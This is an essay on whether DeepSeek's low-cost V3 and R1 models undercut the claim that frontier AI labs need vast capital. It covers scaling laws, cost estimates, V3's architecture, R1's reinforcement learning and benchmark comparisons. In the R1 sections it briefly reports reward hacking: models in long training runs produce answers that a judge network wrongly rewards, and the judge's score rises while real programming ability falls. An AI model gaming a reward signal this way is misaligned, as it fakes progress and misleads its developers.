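# Do cheap training breakthroughs such as DeepSeek's undercut the argument that frontier AI requires vast capital?

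## Before DeepSeek: why the frontier was thought to need ever more capital

The capital-requirement argument holds that staying at the frontier of artificial intelligence (AI) takes so much money that a lab must raise outside capital and earn commercial revenue. The frontier is the highest general capability of any lab's models at a given date. Two American companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), began with the stated aim of making advanced AI go well for humanity, and both have used the argument to explain why an organization with that aim takes investors' money and sells products. In December 2024 and January 2025, a Chinese company, DeepSeek, released two strong models, V3 and R1. The argument began to look doubtful because DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, which a charity could afford.

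How doubtful depends on which part of it the figure hits. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An organization needs frontier models of its own to have much influence on the safety of AI.
2. Building frontier models takes sums of money that grow each year.
3. Only investors and customers supply sums of that size.
4. So a safety-focused lab must commercialize.

### Who held the argument

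OpenAI committed itself to premise 1 in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. The company wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, gave more detailed reasons based on the needs of safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers cannot make much progress on them with weaker ones. It also says that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models do turn out to be very dangerous, it adds, the evidence will probably have to come from large models. A footnote says that paying for access to another company's model would not be enough, because examining a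 model's internal workings and training it further both require having the model in-house.

These reasons support a slightly weaker claim than premise 1. Anthropic worried about safety research on systems "far behind the frontier", and a lab that trails by six months is arguably not far behind. Anthropic did not specify how long a lag it could tolerate, but the length matters a lot once older capabilities become cheap.

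OpenAI came to believe that it needed far more capital than it had first expected. OpenAI (2024) recalled that its founders had expected progress to depend on the ideas of top researchers, with supercomputers mattering less, and that it had raised $137 million in cash donations, plus computing credits. In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would have to invest "billions of dollars" in computing and staff, and it set up a "capped-profit" company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake. It estimated at the time that the whole project would require on the order of $10 billion. It planned to concentrate on research and hoped to leave the question of how to earn a return until after it had built safe artificial general intelligence. By 2020, by its own account, it could not raise more capital without showing that its technology could earn revenue, so it built a product.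 In late December 2024, the same week in which DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI proposed a more conventional corporate structure because it needed "more capital than we'd imagined".

Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years, according to a pitch deck that TechCrunch obtained in 2023 and Slashdot described in *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*. It expected to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest of the day. Anthropic also predicted in the deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the venture capital firm a16z in 2023 that the most expensive models cost about $100 million, and forecast $1 billion for the next year and perhaps $10 billion for 2025. By April 2024, The Decoder reported,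 he estimated that the models then in training cost closer to $1 billion each.

Neither company dropped the argument after DeepSeek. OpenAI (2025) repeated the Charter's sentence about the cutting edge in a letter to California's attorney general. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model to behave, still describes commercial success as what allows the company to do frontier research and influence policy and industry norms.

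People raising money have a motive to forecast high costs, so it helps to know why costs would grow and what outsiders found when they measured them.

### What the money buys

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set most of them in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and training adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Inference means running a trained model to answer requests.

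Researchers measure the work of training in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. For the usual design of language model there is a rule of thumb, which appears for instance in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects the model. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

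The chips that do this work are mostly GPUs, and the usual unit for pricing a training run is the GPU-hour, one chip used for one hour. Ten thousand chips running for 1,000 hours make 10 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rent of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $30 million. A developer can lower the cost by using fewer FLOP to get the same result, by getting more FLOP out of each GPU-hour, or by finding cheaper chips.

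When someone quotes "the cost of a model", the figure often covers only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Before it come experiments, failed runs and the generation of training data, which together make up research compute. Afterwards comes the cost of serving users, which rises with the number of customers. The amounts can be wildly different. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs of released models. In a related analysis that draws on press reports, Epoch AI put the company's inference bill for the same year at $1.8 billion. (For 2026, OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of computing in all, by Epoch AI's count.)

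### Why the bills were expected to grow

The theoretical support for premise 2 is a set of regularities called scaling laws. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them then at OpenAI, measured how the loss of a language model, roughly its error in predicting text, depends on the model's size, the amount of data and the compute. In each case the loss fell along a power law, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of over ten million. In its basic form the law for compute is

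L(C) = L∞ + k × C^(−α)

where L∞ is a floor below which the loss does not go, k is a constant and α is a small exponent. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times as much compute then removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. Halving that loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times.

A lab that wants steady improvement this way must therefore keep multiplying its compute, rather than adding a fixed amount each year. Anthropic attributed the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, mostly to a 250-fold increase in compute. In 2023, it expected the largest models to use about 1,000 times more compute within five years. OpenAI increased training compute roughly 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5, which Epoch AI notes as an exception.

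Scaling laws are curves that researchers have fitted to experimental results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes them as local empirical models whose slopes differ from one regime to another, rather than as a universal theorem. They also predict loss, so it takes judgment to estimate how much more useful a model with lower loss will be. Anthropic acknowledged this when it called its own extrapolation "informed intuition". Still, the pattern had held over seven orders of magnitude, and the labs reasonably bet on it.

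### What the bills looked like by 2024

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the most thorough public estimate of training costs from that period. It covers 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. It calculates the cost of each final training run as the value the hardware lost during the run plus the cost of electricity. By this measure, costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Pricing final training runs at cloud rental rates instead roughly doubled the individual costs but barely changed the growth rate, which was 2.5 times a year.

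GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the most expensive to train, at $40 million. In 2024, extending the trend from there gave a cost of about $1 billion for a final training run by the start of 2027. Amodei forecast an even steeper rise.

Forty million dollars may look modest beside talk of billions. It is the smallest of several defensible answers to the question of what GPT-4 cost:

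| What the figure covers | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware wear and energy, final run only | $40 million |
| Hardware wear over the whole development, experiments included | $90 million |
| Buying the training hardware outright | $800 million |

Labs must also pay staff. In the four models for which Cottier and colleagues estimated it, pay for researchers and engineers, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of total development cost. The $800 million matters most for an argument about capital, because a lab that buys its own cluster has to find the whole sum before the training run, even though it still owns most of the value afterwards. A lab that rents can avoid this, but only if someone else has already built the cluster and is willing to rent it out.

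These estimates were probably low for the leading labs. Cottier and colleagues assumed that the total compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run. Epoch AI's later figures for OpenAI imply a ratio nearer ten, although they cover the whole company's research in one year rather than the development of one model.

This trend gives premise 2 only limited support. The study tracks how much leading developers spent, whereas the premise is about how much they needed to spend. The sample also includes only models that used exceptional amounts of compute, so it would have excluded a model that matched the frontier on a small budget. Cottier and colleagues warned that rapid innovation could bring large efficiency gains that historical data would not predict. They also named governments, alongside the largest companies, as institutions able to pay for frontier training,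 and premise 3 leaves governments out.

### Cheaper every year, and dearer every year

Algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, had been improving for years before 2024 through better methods and data. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years and about $1.6 million in four, even if chip prices did not fall. The trend therefore implied that a model as good as GPT-4 would eventually be cheap to train.

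The rate is uncertain. In a later review of the evidence, Epoch AI gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and suspected that better data accounts for much of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the measured gains depend on scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, beat its predecessor by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and by 26 at thirty times that compute. Both compute budgets are tiny by current standards, so the pattern may not hold at current scales. Where it does hold, a new method can be worth more to a lab with a larger budget.

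The price of a given capability fell fast while the price of the frontier rose by a factor of 2.4 a year, because labs spent the savings on better models. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the compute, a lab can train last year's model for a third of the price, or it can keep its budget and train a model that would have needed three times the compute under the old method. If its rivals keep their budgets, a lab that cuts its own falls behind. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that estimating progress requires multiplying together the growth in spending, in hardware performance and in algorithms. Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had over the period they studied.

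### Three things "cheap training" could mean

Someone who says that training has become cheap may be claiming that little capital suffices:

1. to reach a past frontier level;
2. to match today's frontier;
3. to stay at the frontier year after year.

Reaching a past level of capability cheaply is consistent with premise 2, because improving efficiency predicts it and the cost of reaching the frontier can keep rising anyway. It does challenge premise 1, because if last year's models are good enough for serious safety research, an organization can do that research without being at the frontier. Premise 3 faces a less obvious threat. Epoch AI points out that a follower, meaning a developer that reaches a capability after a leading lab has shown it to be possible, could learn what works and replicate the leader's results for a fraction of the original cost. If that happens quickly, investors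 have less reason to fund the original work. Capital would then become harder to raise, though the leaders would need as much as before.

Matching today's frontier on a small budget would contradict premise 2, at least for the date of the match. Showing such a match requires comparing the newcomer's model with the best models that any lab has at that date (or with the best public models, if unreleased ones are excluded) and counting everything the newcomer spent. Even a real match might not be repeated, because the newcomer may have relied on discoveries that the leaders paid for, and the leaders can adopt its methods and apply them with far more compute.

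If a lab could stay at the frontier cheaply, premise 2 would be false and the conclusion would lose its support. Premise 3 might still be true of very large sums, but no lab would need them. OpenAI's early donors gave $137 million in cash. A lab that could stay at the frontier for several years on that much, including research, staff and computing, would not need shareholders or customers. One model release, however cheap, could not show that this is possible, because that would take a record of several years.

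## December 2024: how DeepSeek-V3 was trained for $5.6 million

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it. The accompanying *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the $5.6 million figure in a table in the introduction and includes enough detail for outsiders to recalculate and test it.

### The sum

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a variant of NVIDIA's H100, with slower links between chips, that NVIDIA made for China to comply with US export rules. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, and each trillion took about 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster. Two short stages followed. In the first, context extension, DeepSeek trained the model to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, where pretraining had used 4,000. In the second, post-training, it taught the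 model to follow instructions, with 1.5 million worked examples and then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek multiplied the hours by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

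Pretraining makes up 96% of the total. The post-training line is tiny, equal to about two and a half hours on the full cluster.

DeepSeek measured the chip-hours used to train V3 and multiplied them by an assumed rental price. It didn't actually pay rent, because it trained the model on its own cluster. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, estimates that buying a standard network to link 2,048 chips costs about $9 million, not including the chips.

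DeepSeek disclosed that the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a model with and without some component to measure its contribution. So $5.6 million is the cost of the final training run. The paper describes several of the excluded experiments, on test models of about 230 billion parameters. If each was a separate run, those experiments used about a sixth as much compute as V3's pretraining. The table also has no line for R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released the following month, although an internal version of R1 generated some of the answers that DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

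### Checking it

The rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D gives a first test. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and N here is the number in use:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pretraining come to about 9.6 × 10^9 seconds of chip time. Dividing the total number of pretraining operations by this time gives 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion per second in 8-bit arithmetic and 989 trillion in 16-bit, and the H800 matches it in both. V3's chips therefore ran at about 17% of their 8-bit peak, or 35% of their 16-bit peak.

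By this calculation, the chips ran at 17% of their 8-bit peak, so the reported hours were clearly enough to do the work. If DeepSeek had reported only a quarter of those hours, the chips would have had to run at 70% of peak, which is too high to believe. The calculation cannot rule out that DeepSeek used more hours than it reported and got even less out of each chip.

Zhao and colleagues later reported that the cluster had a measured throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is within about 0.1% of the figure in the table. They put the speed of each chip at 385 to 432 trillion operations per second, depending on how they count the computation for attention, which the rule of thumb leaves out. They count 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of thumb, which raises the pretraining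 total to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

These are still DeepSeek's own measurements. When R1 made the company famous in January 2025, many people suspected that it had understated its costs. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and described the figures as, if anything, high for a model with this design. (It put the chips at 23% of their 8-bit peak because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one DeepSeek turned out to have.) Some of the suspicion came from comparing V3 with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model that took about twice as much compute to train and did clearly worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed V3's advantage to better methods and possibly better data. A second check, in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), used general formulas for training cost to predict 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because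 it assumed cheaper computing.

Anyone can count the parameters in the released files, as Epoch AI did, but the number of training tokens comes from DeepSeek and is hard to verify from outside. It is at least in line with other large models. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for its largest Llama 3 model, and Alibaba used 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Even if DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million, still very little by the standards of the leading labs.

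### Using 37 billion parameters out of 671 billion

Like other modern language models, V3 is a stack of layers. Each of its 61 layers has an attention step, which relates a token to the ones before it, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A dense model uses all of its parameters to process every token.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only a small part of its parameters is in use for each token. In 58 of the 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 much smaller ones, called experts. One of them processes every token. For the other 256, the layer works as follows:

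1. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for each expert, according to how well the token matches a vector that the expert has learned.
2. It picks the eight experts with the highest scores and sends the token to them.
3. It adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores, together with the output of the expert that processes everything.

Different tokens go to different experts, so the model can store far more than a dense model with 37 billion parameters, while the compute for each token depends mainly on the 37 billion parameters that process it. This was by far the largest saving. Zhao and colleagues put the compute needed to train on one token at 250 billion FLOP for V3, against 394 billion for a dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest.

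Researchers had built language models this way since at least 2017, and DeepSeek had used its own variant, with many small experts and a shared one, in V2 earlier in 2024. V2 had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion per token.

A well-known weakness of this design is that if most tokens go to a few experts, the chips that hold the others sit idle and those experts learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because it pushes tokens towards less suitable experts. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus. After every training step, it slightly lowered the bonus for overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek's researchers had proposed the method in August 2024, and V3 was its first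 use at this scale.

The new method improved quality modestly. DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter test model on 578 billion tokens with each method. With the new one, the model scored 74.5 rather than 70.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 67.2 rather than 68.3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. In smaller tests, a penalty that required balance only across a whole batch of text, rather than within each passage, worked just as well as the bonus. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the looser requirement, which leaves experts free to specialize, and that the bonus was one convenient way to achieve it.

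### A smaller memory for attention

A language model generating text keeps a record of every earlier token so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. In the standard design, each layer's record of a token consists of two vectors, a key and a value, for each attention head. The heads are parallel copies of the attention step. V3 has 128 heads per layer and 128 numbers in each vector, so the standard design would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer for each token.

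With multi-head latent attention, V3 stores one compressed vector of 512 numbers per token in each layer, plus 64 numbers that encode the token's position, and computes keys and values from these. At two bytes per number, 576 numbers in each of 61 layers take up 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 kilobytes per token, even though Meta had already reduced its storage by letting groups of attention heads share keys and values.

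Shrinking the record does little to lower the $5.6 million training cost, because the record matters when a model generates text, which pretraining does not require. It does make V3 cheaper to serve, especially with long inputs, and it makes reinforcement learning cheaper, since the model has to write so much text. DeepSeek introduced the technique with V2 and found in its own experiments that it also improved the model's performance compared with other ways of shrinking the record, though Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust that result.

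### Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and the H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast, but eight bits can represent only 256 different values. If a table contains one very large number, scaling the table to fit it rounds many of the small numbers to zero.

DeepSeek dealt with this by scaling numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the network and in blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It also found that the chips add up products of 8-bit numbers with only about 14 bits of precision, which in one test caused errors of nearly 2%, so it moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the scoring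 of experts, at higher precision throughout.

To test whether the 8-bit method reduced quality, DeepSeek trained two models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, once with that method and once with 16-bit numbers. The loss differed by less than 0.25% throughout training. But the margin for error was narrow. When DeepSeek applied the coarser blocks to one of the training calculations, training of a 16-billion-parameter model broke down.

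In theory, the method doubles the speed of the operations it covers, but DeepSeek did not report how much time it saved in practice. NVIDIA's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, but according to Zhao and colleagues, V3 was the first large open model trained this way.

### Computing while the data travels

Mixture-of-experts models need less arithmetic, but they have to move a lot of data. V3's experts were spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so almost every token had to travel to other chips and back in almost every layer. Epoch AI estimated that if all this traffic went over the network between servers, sending the tokens to their experts would take about 11 days over the whole run. The results then have to come back, and the backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, requires similar traffic. Altogether, communication could easily have taken longer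 than the 55 days the run lasted.

The H800 further slowed communication between chips because NVIDIA had cut the speed of the connections inside each server from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek said its chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

DeepSeek reduced the traffic by sending each token to experts on at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, then reaches the right chips over the faster links inside. DeepSeek also designed a schedule, called DualPipe, to overlap the remaining communication with computation. It pairs the forward pass of one batch of text with the backward pass of another, so the chips do the arithmetic for one batch while data for the other is in transit. If communication and computation take equal time, overlapping them fully cuts the total time nearly in half.

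DualPipe was new, though it built on published schedules. It requires two copies of the parameters in memory, and 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip handle communication instead of arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues found that the chips still spent about 2 seconds of each 19.9-second training step waiting for work from other stages of the pipeline.

### Predicting two tokens at once

During pretraining, V3 predicted the next token and, through a small extra module, the one after it. The second prediction gives the model more to learn from in each passage but adds a little to the cost of training, so any saving comes from getting a better model out of the same data. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, adding the second prediction raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5 to 53.7. Most other scores improved by a point or two, and MMLU fell by about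 one.

The extra module can also make the finished model generate text about 1.8 times as fast. V3 can use it to predict the second token in advance and then check the prediction, which is right 85% to 90% of the time. DeepSeek adapted the idea from research others had published earlier in 2024.

### Compared with Llama 3.1 405B

The best public comparison for V3 is Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, and Meta documented its model about as thoroughly as DeepSeek documented V3. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the compute and the speed of the chips. Its model card gives the GPU-hours and is reproduced in Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*.

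| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| FLOP per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion |
| Pretraining compute | about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | up to 16,384 H100s |
| Operations per second per chip | 385–432 trillion | 380–430 trillion |
| GPU-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
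| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.6 million | $62 million |

V3 took about one eleventh of the GPU-hours, almost entirely because its training used fewer FLOP per token, by a factor of 9.8. Training on slightly less text accounts for another 5%, and everything else for less than 10%.

The speeds per chip are almost the same, even though DeepSeek trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. DeepSeek's engineering made up for the time that a mixture-of-experts model loses to communication. Without that work, V3 would have needed the same number of FLOP but many more GPU-hours.

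Part of DeepSeek's elevenfold saving reflects a choice by Meta, which knew about mixture-of-experts models but chose a dense one because it expected training to be more stable. (DeepSeek reported that its own run was also stable and never had to return to an earlier version of the model.) At the rates of algorithmic progress that Ho and colleagues and Epoch AI estimated, the five months between the two models should have reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of only about 1.5 to 2.6. The rest of the gap is probably due more to the expense of Meta's design than to a sudden jump by DeepSeek. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek was still about six months behind the leading American labs in training efficiency. Those labs do not publish their training costs, so outsiders cannot make the same table for them.

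How the cheaper model compares with Llama depends somewhat on the test. Before post-training, V3 beat Llama on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek ran, scoring 61.6 against 49.0 on a set of competition mathematics problems, for example. Llama was slightly better at plain text prediction, the quantity that scaling laws describe, with 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548 on a standard collection of texts (lower is better). DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training data, which would help more with benchmarks like the mathematics problems than with text prediction.

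### Compared with the best models of the month

DeepSeek also tested the finished V3 against GPT-4o from OpenAI and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The scores below are percentages:

| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 75.9 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 51.1 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
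| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9 | 17.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.5 | 28.4 | 33.4 | 36.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

V3 beat Llama on all six benchmarks. It led all the other models compared in mathematics and contest programming, but trailed Claude on science questions and on repairing real software, which is closer to what paying customers want.

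The table warrants caution. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, and it used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o even though it had access to the November version, which it included in a different comparison. The lead in mathematics also comes partly from R1. When DeepSeek trained its previous model, V2.5, on answers written by R1, the score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 83.2, and the answers became about twice as long.

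The most important omission is o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and the full model in early December. DeepSeek claimed the best mathematics results only among models that do not use a long chain of thought, though it noted that V3 beat the preview of o1 on some tests.

V3 supports the first of the three claims about cheap training, that reaching a past frontier level takes little capital. According to Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page, Meta's model ranked second among the 67 models Epoch was tracking at the time of its release. Five months later, DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most tests with a tenth of the compute. But this support holds only for the final training run. The $5.6 million figure does not show how much capital a company needs before it can carry out such a run.

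V3 gives much weaker support to the second claim, that matching today's frontier takes little capital. It was close to the best models that answer directly, ahead on some tests and behind on others, but OpenAI had already advanced the public frontier with o1. A single release could not settle the third claim, about staying at the frontier year after year.

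## January 2025: R1 and the claim that the capital barrier had fallen

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, on January 20, 2025, less than four weeks after V3. OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought from users and published little about how it had trained the model. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). A peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), appeared in *Nature* that September and disclosed the training cost.

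### R1-Zero: learning from problems with checkable answers

DeepSeek began with an experimental model called R1-Zero. It started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions. The usual next step is to train the model on worked solutions, but people have to write or check those, and DeepSeek suspected that they also limit a model to human ways of solving problems. So it skipped that step and went straight to reinforcement learning.

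DeepSeek used problems whose answers a program can check. The training set included about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. In mathematics, a final answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, DeepSeek ran the code against test cases. The model could receive a further reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format, but the content of the reasoning was not rewarded. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge these answers, because models in long training runs tend to find answers that such a network wrongly rewards, a problem known as reward hacking.

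To turn rewards into changes in the model, DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method its researchers had proposed in 2024. It compares several answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question.
2. A program gives each answer a reward r.
3. Each answer gets an advantage A, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group: A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).
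4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely, and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to A.

Suppose the model writes four answers to each of three questions:

| Question | Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Easy | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
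| Too hard | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

Training reinforces a right answer more strongly when the question is hard than when it is easy. If every answer in a group is wrong, comparing them provides no training signal. To stop a single batch from changing the model too much, DeepSeek limited how far one update could usefully shift a token's probability and penalized drift from a reference copy of the model, which it refreshed every 400 steps.

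The older standard method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. That network is usually about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, the older method did nearly as well as GRPO once DeepSeek had tuned it carefully, so GRPO's advantage is mostly that it is cheaper and easier to run.

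In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while human competitors averaged about 38%. The score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens. The answers also grew much longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although DeepSeek had rewarded only right answers and the required format. Checking and retrying evidently led to more right answers, so training reinforced them.

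All this depended on starting with a strong model. If a model solves a problem 15% of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one that is right. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, the chance is only 15%, and the model learns nothing from most groups. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer, whereas models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially.

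### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but unpleasant to use. It switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, and it scored 46.6% on a test of following precise instructions, against 86.1% for V3. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in four stages:

1. *Worked examples.* DeepSeek collected correct solutions from R1-Zero, had V3 and human annotators rewrite them in a readable style, and trained V3-Base on a few thousand of them.
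2. *RL on checkable problems.* This followed the R1-Zero method, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. *More examples.* The resulting model wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
4. *RL on everything.* DeepSeek combined checkable problems with general requests, for which neural networks judged how helpful and harmless the answers were.

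DeepSeek had avoided such judges for reasoning problems, and in the final stage it used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. It limited them because, in one experiment, the helpfulness judge's score kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

The table shows scores for R1-Zero and for R1 after each stage. Codeforces is a programming contest site that rates its competitors. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model picks the tested model's answer over a reference answer.

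| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| R1 after worked examples | 59.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| R1 after RL on checkable problems | 74.0% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| R1 after more examples | 78.1% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| Finished R1 | 79.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's ability in competition mathematics, and it scored higher than R1 on graduate-level science questions, 75.8% to 71.5%. R1's longer training recipe improved programming and turned a capable but awkward model into one people wanted to use.

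### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 17 version of o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
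| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (broad exam questions) | 88.5% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

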